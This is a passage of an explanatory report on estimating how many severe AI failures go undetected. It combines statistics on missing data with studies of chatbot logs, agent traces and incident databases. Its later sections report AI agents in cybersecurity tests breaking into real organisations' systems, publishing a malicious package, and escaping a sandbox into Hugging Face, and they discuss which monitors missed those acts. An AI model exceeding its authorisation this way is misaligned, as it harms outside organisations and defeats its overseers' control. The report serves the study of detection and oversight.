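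$$d = \frac{\text{share of other companies with an exposed fraud}}{\text{share of Andersen's clients with an exposed fraud}}.$$

The true fraud rate cancels out because it is assumed to be the same in both groups. The best estimate of $d$ is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which implies that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients had not looked worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, which supports the assumption of equal fraud rates. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is harder to defend, and if some were missed, the true detection probability is lower than estimated.

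The estimate varies with the definition of fraud. It is 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, and 0.52 for cases in which the US securities regulator, the SEC, took enforcement action. The SEC tends to act on serious violations, so the higher figure may mean that serious frauds are easier to detect. But it may instead reflect the method, which works less well for SEC cases than for the other two groups.

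*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier study of reported frauds at large US companies, found that detection relied heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than on investors, auditors or the SEC. Concern for reputation seemed to be a weak motive for exposing fraud, except among journalists in large cases. That exception should make large frauds easier to detect. Financial rewards and access to information also made people more likely to come forward. However, the organisers of a large fraud might have more money to buy an employee's silence. Because the study covers only frauds that came to light, it cannot show which effect is stronger.

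A severe failure can prevent its own detection without anyone intending to hide it. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that patients who die before they reach a hospital cannot be admitted, which makes hospital treatment look more protective than it is. A database of hospital admissions would miss those patients as well as the mildest cases, so the probability of detecting a case would rise with severity and then fall for the illnesses that kill fastest. Averaging that probability over all severe cases could hide the fall.

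A failure can also disable the detector. If an AI agent fills a server's disk, the monitoring software may stop saving records just as the agent begins to damage other files. A fault too small to fill the disk would have left a complete record.

Other failures do a lot of harm in total but too little to each person for many to complain. If an agent overcharges a million customers by 50 cents each, the loss is $500,000, but few customers will query their bills. A customer who lost $500 would be much more likely to complain, although the total harm is a thousand times smaller.

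Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Hefley and colleagues describe a hypothetical species that observers detect most often near developed areas, which its larger groups tend to avoid. Observers could miss a larger share of the large groups than of the small ones, even if a large group is easier to see than a small one in the same place. Similarly, reviewers might find severe errors more easily than minor ones within every task, yet miss a larger share of the severe errors overall if most of them occur in tasks that are hard to check.

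### Harm that grows until somebody notices

An error can be severe because nobody noticed it. Suppose 100 identical errors in an AI agent's work each cause one unit of harm per day until somebody finds them. Each has the same constant chance of discovery, so that half are found within 30 days. When the company closes its log of discovered errors on day 30, the 50 errors in it have caused an average of 13 units each. The other 50 have caused 30 units each, and will have caused an average of 73 by the time somebody finds them.

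Anybody who compared the two groups would conclude that the company's detectors miss the worst errors. But the errors were identical, and the detectors were equally likely to find any of them. More generally, if an error causes $h$ units of harm per day and the chance of discovery is a constant $\lambda$ per day, its expected harm is

$$\frac{h}{\lambda}.$$

Halving the chance of discovery therefore does as much damage as doubling the harm per day.

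Potential harm avoids this problem because it does not depend on when somebody finds the error. Using it instead of actual harm can even reverse whether severe errors appear easier or harder to detect. Suppose an agent makes 100 payment errors that would each lose $10,000 and another 100 that would each lose $100. Reviewers check large payments more carefully, and stop 90 of the large errors and 50 of the small ones before any money leaves. If severity is measured by potential harm, the detection rate rises with severity, from 50% to 90%. If it is measured by actual harm, the detection rate falls with severity, because the reviewers caught all 140 errors that did no harm and none of the 60 that did.

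The answer can also change with the date if harm is what alerts people to an error. Suppose people notice an error once it has caused 100 units of harm. An error that causes 50 units a day will be in the log after two days, while one that causes one unit a day will take 100 days. On day 30, the log contains only the more dangerous error, which has also done more actual harm. After day 100, it contains both, and each had caused 100 units of harm when it was noticed, although one was fifty times as dangerous.

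This affects how to interpret the evidence from other fields. Some of the tax evaders prosecuted by the US government had hidden income for several years, so the amounts were large partly because nobody had found them sooner. But their use of shell companies suggests that many planned from the start to hide a lot of money. If so, detection would also become less likely as potential harm increased. In the crash study, the driver's injuries came before the officer wrote anything, so the missing record cannot have caused them. It could still affect the fetus, because a pregnant woman with apparently minor injuries may need monitoring that she will not receive if nobody asks whether she is pregnant.

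Detecting a corporate fraud can itself add to the recorded harm. Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that a fraud costs a company 25% of its equity value if it is detected and 11% if it is not. The 25% is the fall in value when the fraud becomes public, and some of that fall may be a reaction to the exposure. The higher figure therefore may not mean that the detected frauds were worse to begin with.

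Actual harm is the right measure of the total damage errors have done, but potential harm is better for judging whether detectors miss severe errors. However, reviewers have to estimate what would have happened, and they may disagree.

### Judging a particular type of failure

For any type of failure, a company can ask who would notice it, how soon, and whether the failure itself would stop them. The answers for a few hypothetical failures of an AI agent might look like this:

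| Failure | Who would notice? | How soon? | Would the failure stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a customer's database | The customer | Within hours | No |
| Overcharges a million customers by 50 cents | An accountant who checks the totals | At the next audit, if at all | No, but customers have little reason to complain |
| Makes a plausible mistake in a tax return | A tax inspector | Months or years later | No |
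| Adds a security hole to a program | A security reviewer or an attacker | Perhaps never | An attacker would probably keep it secret |
| Turns off logging and then deletes files | Somebody who needs the files | When they next open them | Partly, because there is no record of the cause |

Showing whether detection rises or falls with severity requires comparing a failure with a milder one of the same kind. A large mistake on a tax return is probably easier to detect than a small one, even if both returns look equally plausible, because an inspector is more likely to examine a large claim. But if the large mistake is in a complicated foreign investment that the inspector does not understand, it is probably harder to detect.

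The person named in the table must also be someone who would actually look and could report what they find. A company may name a reviewer who sees only one run in a hundred, or a customer who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If it cannot name anybody better, $d_s$ may be close to zero for that failure, and an empty log is very weak evidence that the failure is rare.

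## What do records of AI failures show about the ones that were missed?

To measure the detection probability $d_s$ for an AI system, somebody has to find errors that the usual detectors missed, then grade both those and the recorded errors by severity. Researchers and developers have begun looking for missed errors in chatbot conversations, records of agents' work and archives of safety tests. Most of the work described here counts failures without grading them, so it provides better evidence of how many go undetected than of how severe those are. In this section, severity means actual harm unless stated otherwise.

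### Users who give no sign of a problem

Chatbot users see far more errors than any reviewer could, but they often say nothing. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection whose users received free access in exchange for the release of their conversations. Potts and Sudhof left out immediate refusals and conversations labelled as adversarial or explicit, so the sample contains little deliberate misuse.

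Checking a single conversation by hand can take a lot of research, for example when the user wants help with complicated code, so Potts and Sudhof used language models as annotators. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first tagged each turn for 63 signals, such as the chatbot contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Opus 4.6 then read a short summary of the tags, without the conversation, and decided whether the chatbot had failed and whether the user had reacted to the failure.

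Opus 4.6 found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 12% of these the failure was visible, meaning the user reacted to it, perhaps by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. In 79% it was invisible, because the user gave no sign of a problem. The other 9% were mixed, with the user reacting to some failures but not others. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor that relies on complaints and other overt signals would catch just 12% of failures. But the mixed conversations also contain such signals, so the monitor could flag up to 21% of the conversations with a failure, though it would still miss some of the failures in them.

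The annotators can also miss failures, and nobody knows how often they do. On a test set of 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when they worked from the summary of tags and 86% when they worked from the conversation. The higher agreement may be partly artificial, because both models read the same summary and neither could find a failure that the tags didn't reflect. Agreement was weaker on some of the tags themselves. For factual errors it was 85%, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49.

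The invisible share of failures also depends on whether users had a chance to react. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the conversation could not include a complaint about the answer. Some of these users may have believed a wrong answer, while others may have seen that it was useless and left. In longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%.

Single-message conversations seem to account for most of the invisible failures in Potts and Sudhof's figures, although Potts and Sudhof say they do not. Users reacted to a failure in 13,189 conversations. If all of these were longer conversations, and they make up half of the longer conversations with failures, then about 26,400 longer conversations contained a failure. The remaining conversations with failures, about 36,200, had a single message, and they make up 73% of all those with invisible failures. To measure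 how well its users detect errors, a company should therefore separate the users who kept talking, who reacted to about half of the failures, from those who left after one answer. Even when a user reacts, the error doesn't enter the company's log unless a person or a program reads the conversation.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern still holds by having four newer models, including Opus 4.6 itself, answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible. The newer models' true failure rate may be higher, because Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of models in its own class. Potts and Sudhof argue that it could reliably detect the older models' failures because it was much more capable than they were, but it had no such advantage over the newer models.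 The share of invisible failures means much less here, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

Potts and Sudhof did not grade the failures by severity. Their "confidence trap" category, for example, covers any wrong answer that the chatbot gives with confidence and the user accepts, whether it is the date of a film or the dose of a drug. The overall detection rate of 21% doesn't show how often users reacted to severe failures. Suppose that 1,000 of the 62,557 failures were severe. The overall rate would be 21% if users had reacted to all of the severe failures and 19.8% of the others, or to none of the severe failures and 21.4% of the others.

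The study offers a clue about which failures users miss. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where Potts and Sudhof suggest that many users are experts who can easily tell that something is wrong. They worry more about subjects in which users rarely complain. This evidence concerns how easily users can check an answer, and it is relevant to severity only if the answers that are hard to check also do the most damage.

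### Reviewers and automated labels

A company that can't rely on its users can have people or software examine records of what its agents did. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested how well automated labels describe such records. They gave AI agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator, and gave each calculator result a 15% chance of being wrong. For example, a whole number could be off by one or two, or have two neighbouring digits swapped. The agents' instructions did not include a warning that the calculator could be wrong.

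Adeniji and colleagues stored both the true result and the one the agent received, so they knew where every fault was. Software labelled each run by whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent had re-checked the calculator, and whether the wrong number had spread into later steps. The main experiment covered up to 1,000 runs per model.

The labels often disagreed about the same run. Most commonly, an agent received a wrong number and then used a different, often correct one, without repeating the calculation or mentioning a problem. Depending on the model, this happened in 10% to 85% of the faults whose effect the software could determine. A company that counted only wrong final answers would record many of these runs as successes and might never learn that its calculator was faulty, and the next agent to use it might accept the wrong number.

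Sometimes the software could not determine whether a fault had spread, because neither the wrong number nor the right one appeared again. In a pilot with 30 problems per model, this happened with 12 of 17 faults for gpt-oss-20b and 56 of 155 for nemotron-3-ultra. Counting these cases as "no failure" would repeat the mistake of treating every blank in a log as a sound run. The software also missed correct answers that were not on the required answer line. On a chemistry task, Llama-3.1-70B left out that line in 25 of 840 runs, but 17 of those 25 gave the correct value elsewhere.

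When people reviewed the records, the labels for re-checking were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29. A company's figure for how often its agents verify their work could therefore mostly reflect how its labelling software assigns those labels.

The task also affected whether agents looked for errors. Several models re-checked the calculator on arithmetic problems, but none did on the chemistry task, where the answers depended on molecular energies that the agents had to look up. Adeniji and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that strong models can reject faulty calculator results when their task is to detect them, and Mittal (2026), who found that agents rarely notice fluent but wrong evidence. A detection probability measured when everyone is looking for faults may therefore be too high for everyday work.

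None of these labels takes harm into account. A result that is off by one counts the same whether it is a number of apples or a number of pills. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how many errors the labels miss and in which tasks, but not about $d_s$. Estimating $d_s$ would require repeating the comparison with errors graded by potential harm, including enough severe ones to measure how often reviewers catch them.

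### What gets into a public incident database

Unlike these experiments, public databases contain some evidence about severity, because most of their entries describe harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a database. The examples in the table are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | A failure that would stop here |
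|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | An agent copies a company's passwords and nobody at the company can tell |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure | A bank blames a clerk for its AI system's mistake |
| Recording | Somebody creates a record, and it survives | A firm deletes its agents' logs after a month |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A legal settlement forbids the victim to talk |
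| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A near miss, if the database lists only actual harm |

Biases at successive filters multiply. Suppose an incident must pass six filters to get into the database. A dramatic incident with an 80% chance of passing each one would have a 26% chance of getting in. A less striking incident with a 50% chance at each filter would have only a 1.6% chance, about 17 times lower, even though the bias at any single filter would not look especially large.

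According to Mengesha and colleagues, incidents are most likely to be recorded if they are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, and if the victims are vocal, well-resourced English speakers. A fatal self-driving car crash is an example. Algorithmic bias that ends in litigation has a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harm to marginalised or remote populations has the lowest chance. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people from certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern.

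This is a judgement about how the databases work, and Mengesha and colleagues give no inclusion probabilities. It suggests that detection rises with severity when one identifiable person suffers obvious harm, but that the databases may miss harm that is severe only in total, like the 50-cent overcharge to each of a million customers.

Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm illustrates how many incidents can be missing from these records. They found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which contains mostly news reports that volunteers submit. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, groups news stories automatically. It produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.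 A raw count from the OECD monitor can therefore include the same incident many times and still omit most incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, scaled it to all US chatbot users, and multiplied the result by the estimated share of undesirable responses. That gave about 2.4 million conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues allow for a twofold error in either direction.

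Hardly any of those conversations are in the databases, where most individual cases involve a death or physical self-harm. If severity means potential harm, a bad response is far more likely to enter a database once the harm has happened, much as outbreak databases contain the patients who were sick enough to go to hospital. But we can't infer from this how likely a death is to be detected. A family may never learn that a relative had confided in a chatbot, and then the death would not pass the attribution filter.

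The same case study shows why a rising count need not mean that chatbots have become more dangerous. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, but the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, because stable biases cancel in a comparison between two periods. It is doubtful that the bias in counts of published incidents was stable here. After several widely reported lawsuits, families and journalists may have become more likely to look for a chatbot's role in a suicide, which would make such cases more likely to be detected.

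The mix of harms in a database calls for similar caution. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Most involved psychological harm or harm to a child's dignity or public image, and they were linked more often to misuse, poor governance or how the system was deployed than to defects in the model. The paper lists reporting bias among the threats to its conclusions. A fake nude image that circulates in a school is probably more likely to be reported than a tutoring program that teaches thousands of children a wrong method, because the image leaves an obvious victim and a shareable record.

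A record of severe harm may contain no single severe error. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a chatbot persona. They point out that a long interaction like this can end in harm without any individual message crossing a safety threshold. A monitor that checks one answer at a time might therefore find nothing wrong.

The entries rarely contain enough information for an outsider to investigate further. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the databases rely on public information and voluntary reports, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. The paper includes two failures that came to light in different ways. In one, an agent changed a user's computer until it no longer worked, and the user wrote about it publicly. In the other,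 security testers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge, so if criminals had done the same, the user would not have known there was anything to report.

### Searching old records for intrusions

Developers can examine records that outsiders never see. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its archives for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

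Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the internet access until the review.

Before the search, a count of known intrusions in these 141,006 runs would have been zero. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 2.1 intrusions per 100,000 runs, but the search found 4.3. The main problem with that bound is that nobody had been looking for intrusions. The calculation is also only illustrative, because four of the six runs with intrusions attacked the same company and were therefore not independent.

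The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked the batch containing this incident, in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the test was built by Irregular, the partner that had built the other three.

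| Model | What happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | July |
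| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets, and stopped after concluding that the target was real | July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information | August |

The first search missed the fourth incident because it did not cover the right transcripts. Nothing suggests that severity played a part, and Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three. Retrospective searches can therefore be incomplete, but this incident is not evidence that they miss the worst cases.

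Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but it has limits. Finding all four known cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 47%, since a search with that probability would find all four about 5% of the time. The four cases were also very similar, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, so the scan could be less likely to find an unfamiliar kind of intrusion. About 98% of the transcripts received only the first scan, which could not be expected to find severe errors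 that showed no signs of internet access, such as damage to files inside a test environment. The assessment also did not cover an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations. At the end of August it reported no evidence of agents hacking third parties and promised a more detailed update. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the scan was to detect such hacking. Anthropic's first search had seemed complete until someone happened to find the missing batch.

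Anthropic's routine tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe either. Anthropic had never set a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. When it built simulated tests of this kind after the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise. But the result shows that behaviour can be common under certain conditions and still be absent from the record if nobody tests those conditions. Severity here means potential harm, because the attacks were simulated.

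### Which incident was the most severe?

Anthropic's July report says that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact of the three the company had found by then. Its September assessment expresses the most concern about Mythos 5, which continued its attack despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. That concern is mostly about potential harm rather than actual impact, since a model that disregards such evidence could do more damage elsewhere.

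Anthropic later tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents. New live monitors, which can block an agent while it works, reliably caught these behaviours. One type of offline monitor, which examines records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others it was tested on. That means it would have missed the worst incident if severity is measured by potential harm, but caught the worst and missed a less damaging one if severity is measured by actual harm. The two definitions give opposite answers, as with the hypothetical payment errors, but three incidents are far too few to estimate how detection varies with severity.

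An incident's assessed severity can also change as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. It relied largely on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described real systems as part of a simulation. In September, after experiments that altered the evidence the models saw, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted that evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An analyst grading the incidents in July could have rated their potential harm lower than in September, even though the incidents were on record and nobody disputed that they had happened.

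Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and staff. METR does not seem to have published its findings as of early October 2026, so these severity judgements still come from the models' developer.

### An attack that the victim noticed

The event that prompted Anthropic's search was a severe AI failure that became public within days, which counts against the idea that such failures usually stay hidden. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found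 on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible.

By July 16, the attack had passed the detection filter but not the attribution filter. Until July 20, it could have appeared in a record of cyberattacks while OpenAI's record of failures by its agents remained empty. Something similar happened with the software package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, a public registry. PyPI's security systems identified the package as dangerous and automatically removed it after about an hour, but this did not lead Anthropic to the incident. Anthropic found it only by searching its transcripts.

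The evidence is too limited to conclude that victims notice the most severe attacks and overlook the rest. Hugging Face may have noticed the attack because it was larger, because its staff were watching more closely, or by luck, and the organisations in Anthropic's tests differ from Hugging Face in many ways. We know about the unnoticed intrusions only because Anthropic searched for them. Other developers may have unexamined records of worse intrusions.

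The record also depends on which failures came to light first. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face attack and looked for similar failures, in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment. As in Sharvit and Mandel's simulation, a recorded event determined where people looked next. The current record therefore probably covers intrusions from cybersecurity tests better than other kinds of severe failure, because no comparable event has prompted a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts for those.

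## Can the recorded errors alone reveal how many were missed?

A company cannot tell from its error log alone how many severe errors it missed. To estimate that number without an expensive search through hundreds of millions of transcripts, it also needs an assumption about how errors occur or how people detect them. The estimate is only as good as that assumption. In this section, severity means potential harm.

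### Two severe errors in a million runs

The log in the million-run example contains two severe errors. Since each run adds a severe error to the log with probability $r_s d_s$, the probability of a particular log with $k$ detected severe errors in $n$ runs is

$$(r_s d_s)^k \,(1 - r_s d_s)^{n-k}.$$

The two unknowns appear only as a product, so any pair with the same product fits equally well:

| True severe errors per million runs | $d_{severe}$ | Expected in log | Chance of exactly two in log |
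|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 2 | 27% |

In the last row, every run contains a severe error and the detectors find one in 500,000. This is implausible, but for reasons other than the count of severe errors. For example, the company's customers would have left if every run had contained one.

Even with a billion runs and 2,000 detected severe errors, the company would know the detected rate to within about 4%, but the true rate could still be anything from 2 per million to 1 per run. Statisticians say that $r_s$ and $d_s$ are not separately identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine either value.

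Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, a thesis on workplace safety inspections, shows that the problem remains when one inspection can find several violations. If the number of violations follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and inspectors find each one with probability $d$, the number they find is also Poisson, with mean $\lambda d$, so the recorded counts alone cannot separate $\lambda$ from $d$. Buechel and Muehlheusser, in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, describe the same difficulty for organisations that see only how many offenders their monitors caught. Very different levels of misbehaviour can produce identical records if monitoring intensity also differs.

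Standard methods for missing data are of little use here because they require a marker for each missing value, and a blank in an error log may mean either that no error occurred or that one was missed. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) discuss the same ambiguity in US government records that cover treatment under public health insurance but not private insurance. A zero in these records may mean that a person had no treatment or that a private insurer paid for it. Akpinar and colleagues find that standard methods typically fail to correct the resulting bias.

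### Models that fit equally well

Even a company that knows which runs contained errors can't always work out how many were severe. Suppose it has confirmed 500 errors, but its staff have graded only 400 of them, 360 as mild and 40 as severe. Here are two explanations:

| | Severe errors among the 100 ungraded | Total severe errors | Chance of a grade if mild | Chance of a grade if severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
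| Severity does not affect grading | 10 | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Staff tend to leave severe errors ungraded | 80 | 120 | 95% | 33% |

Grades are missing at random (MAR) in the top row and missing not at random (MNAR) in the bottom row. Both explanations predict exactly 360 mild grades, 40 severe grades and 100 blanks.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that such a pair always exists. For any MNAR model that an analyst fits to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The proof splits the fitted model into two factors:

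$$f(y_{obs}, y_{mis}, R) = f(y_{obs}, R) \times f(y_{mis} \mid y_{obs}, R),$$

where $y_{obs}$ and $y_{mis}$ are the observed and missing values and $R$ records which values are missing. The data can be compared only with $f(y_{obs}, R)$. The other factor describes the missing values and comes entirely from the model's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with one that satisfies MAR, which leaves the fit unchanged. In the example, that means dividing the 100 ungraded errors in the same proportions as the graded ones. If the company had also recorded the task type of every error, the MAR model would do this separately for each task type.

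The MAR counterpart can be absurd. In the million-run log, every recorded verdict is an error. If we treat the blanks as missing verdicts, then under a MAR model with no other variables, the missing verdicts would have to resemble the recorded ones. This model fits the log perfectly, but it implies that all million runs contained an error and that the detectors had a 0.52% chance of finding it, whatever its severity.

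The theorem therefore rules out any general test of whether data are MAR or MNAR. Tsiatis had already proved a comparable result for censored event times. The theorem does not imply that the data are MAR, or that every MAR model fits them. An analyst with good outside reasons to trust a family of models can still use the data to choose between models within it. New evidence, such as grades for some of the 100 ungraded errors, can also show which explanation is closer to the truth.

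Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey the Slovenian government ran a month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Staying at home would count as a "no", so the government wanted to know what share of people would both attend and vote "yes". Many respondents answered "don't know". The estimated share is 69.4% if all missing answers are unfavourable and 90.4% if all are favourable. An earlier analysis with nine models gave estimates from 74% to 89%.

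Four of the nine models matched the observed answers perfectly but disagreed widely about what the undecided people would do. All four have the same MAR counterpart, which gives an estimate of 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues regard this as evidence that a MAR model is a sensible choice for the main analysis. However, it took the vote four weeks later to show that 89.2% was the best estimate, because the models' fit could not have shown it. An error log has no equivalent of the vote. The success of MAR for undecided voters also doesn't make it likely that reviewers notice mild and severe errors equally well.

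### Estimates that come from an assumed distribution

Some statistical models still give a single estimate for MNAR data by assuming how the unseen data are distributed. Suppose reviewers score errors from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe), and their log contains 100, 200, 300, 80 and 10 errors with those scores. An analyst might assume that the true scores are symmetric around 3 and that reviewers catch every error scored 3 or less. The true totals would then be 200 errors scored 4 and 100 scored 5, of which reviewers caught 40% and 10%. Another analyst might assume that reviewers caught everything and that severe errors are rare, which would match the log just as exactly.

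The economist James Heckman developed a more elaborate version of this approach in the 1970s. Economists have often used his selection model to study wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to the ungraded errors, it has one equation for severity and another for whether staff grade the error:

$$S = x\beta + u, \qquad \text{graded if } z\gamma + v > 0.$$

Here $x$ and $z$ are recorded features of the error, such as its task type, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are their effects. The terms $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that affects severity and grading. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, in which $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $v$ has standard deviation 1. The average severity of the graded errors is then

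$$E[S \mid \text{graded}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last term is the bias from selective grading. If $\rho$ is negative, the graded errors are milder than their recorded features would suggest.

If $x$ and $z$ contain the same features, the analyst can distinguish this bias from the ordinary effect of those features only because the ratio $\phi/\Phi$ is curved. The curve comes from assuming normality, so assuming a different distribution would give a different estimate. The ratio is also nearly linear over much of its range, so the estimate can be very unstable.

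Heckman's model is more credible when $z$ includes a variable that affects grading but not severity. Staff workload that day could serve, provided that busy days do not bring worse errors. Under that assumption, if the graded errors are milder on busy days, the difference must come from selective grading. But the analyst still needs the assumed distribution to estimate the severity of errors that staff would leave ungraded even on the quietest day.

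A model that Diggle and Kenward published in 1994 relies on similar assumptions. It applies to studies that measure the same people repeatedly, when some of them drop out. The chance of dropping out at time $t$ may depend on the previous measurement and on the current one, which is missing for anyone who has just left:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{drop out at } t) = \psi_0 + \psi_1 y_{t-1} + \psi_2 y_t.$$

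The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. If $\psi_2$ is zero, the data are MAR, but using a test of $\psi_2 = 0$ to distinguish MAR from MNAR relies on the model's assumption that the complete measurements follow a normal distribution. The data contain no value of $y_t$ for the people who dropped out, so the estimate of $\psi_2$ depends on whether part of that distribution seems to be missing, as with the severity scores above.

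According to Molenberghs and colleagues, several discussants of the 1994 paper, including Laird, Little and Rubin, pointed out that such models are very sensitive to their assumptions. Kenward, one of the four statisticians who proved the 2008 theorem, published an illustration of this sensitivity in 1998. In their paper, the four accept that the 1994 tests can provide evidence about MNAR, but only if the model used as the alternative to MAR is correct.

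### Comparing reviewers

A company can more easily defend its assumptions about detection when it can vary detection without changing the errors. Suppose it divides cases evenly and at random among three reviewers, who find 2, 5 and 9 severe errors per 10,000 cases. Ignoring chance and false alarms, the three sets of cases have the same true rate of severe errors, so the reviewers' detection probabilities must be in the ratio 2 to 5 to 9. The true rate must be at least 9 per 10,000, because the best reviewer cannot find more errors than there are. From the combined log, the company would know only that the rate was at least 5.3, the average across the reviewers.

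Estimates above 9 require an assumption about the best reviewer:

| Best reviewer's detection probability | True severe errors per 10,000 cases | Other reviewers' detection probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 22% and 56% |
| 50% | 18 | 11% and 28% |
| 10% | 90 | 2% and 6% |

In practice, the company would need far more than 10,000 cases per reviewer. With that number, equally good reviewers would differ this much about 10% of the time by chance. It would also have to confirm the flags, since a reviewer who flags many sound runs could appear to be the best. And it should compare reviewers on severe errors alone, because somebody who finds twice as many minor errors may be no better at finding severe ones. (If reviewers check the same cases, the overlap in their findings provides further evidence, which capture-recapture methods use.)

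Dyck and colleagues estimate corporate fraud in the same way. They assume that the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients exposed all the fraud at those companies, just as the best reviewer is assumed to miss nothing.

### Detection controlled estimation

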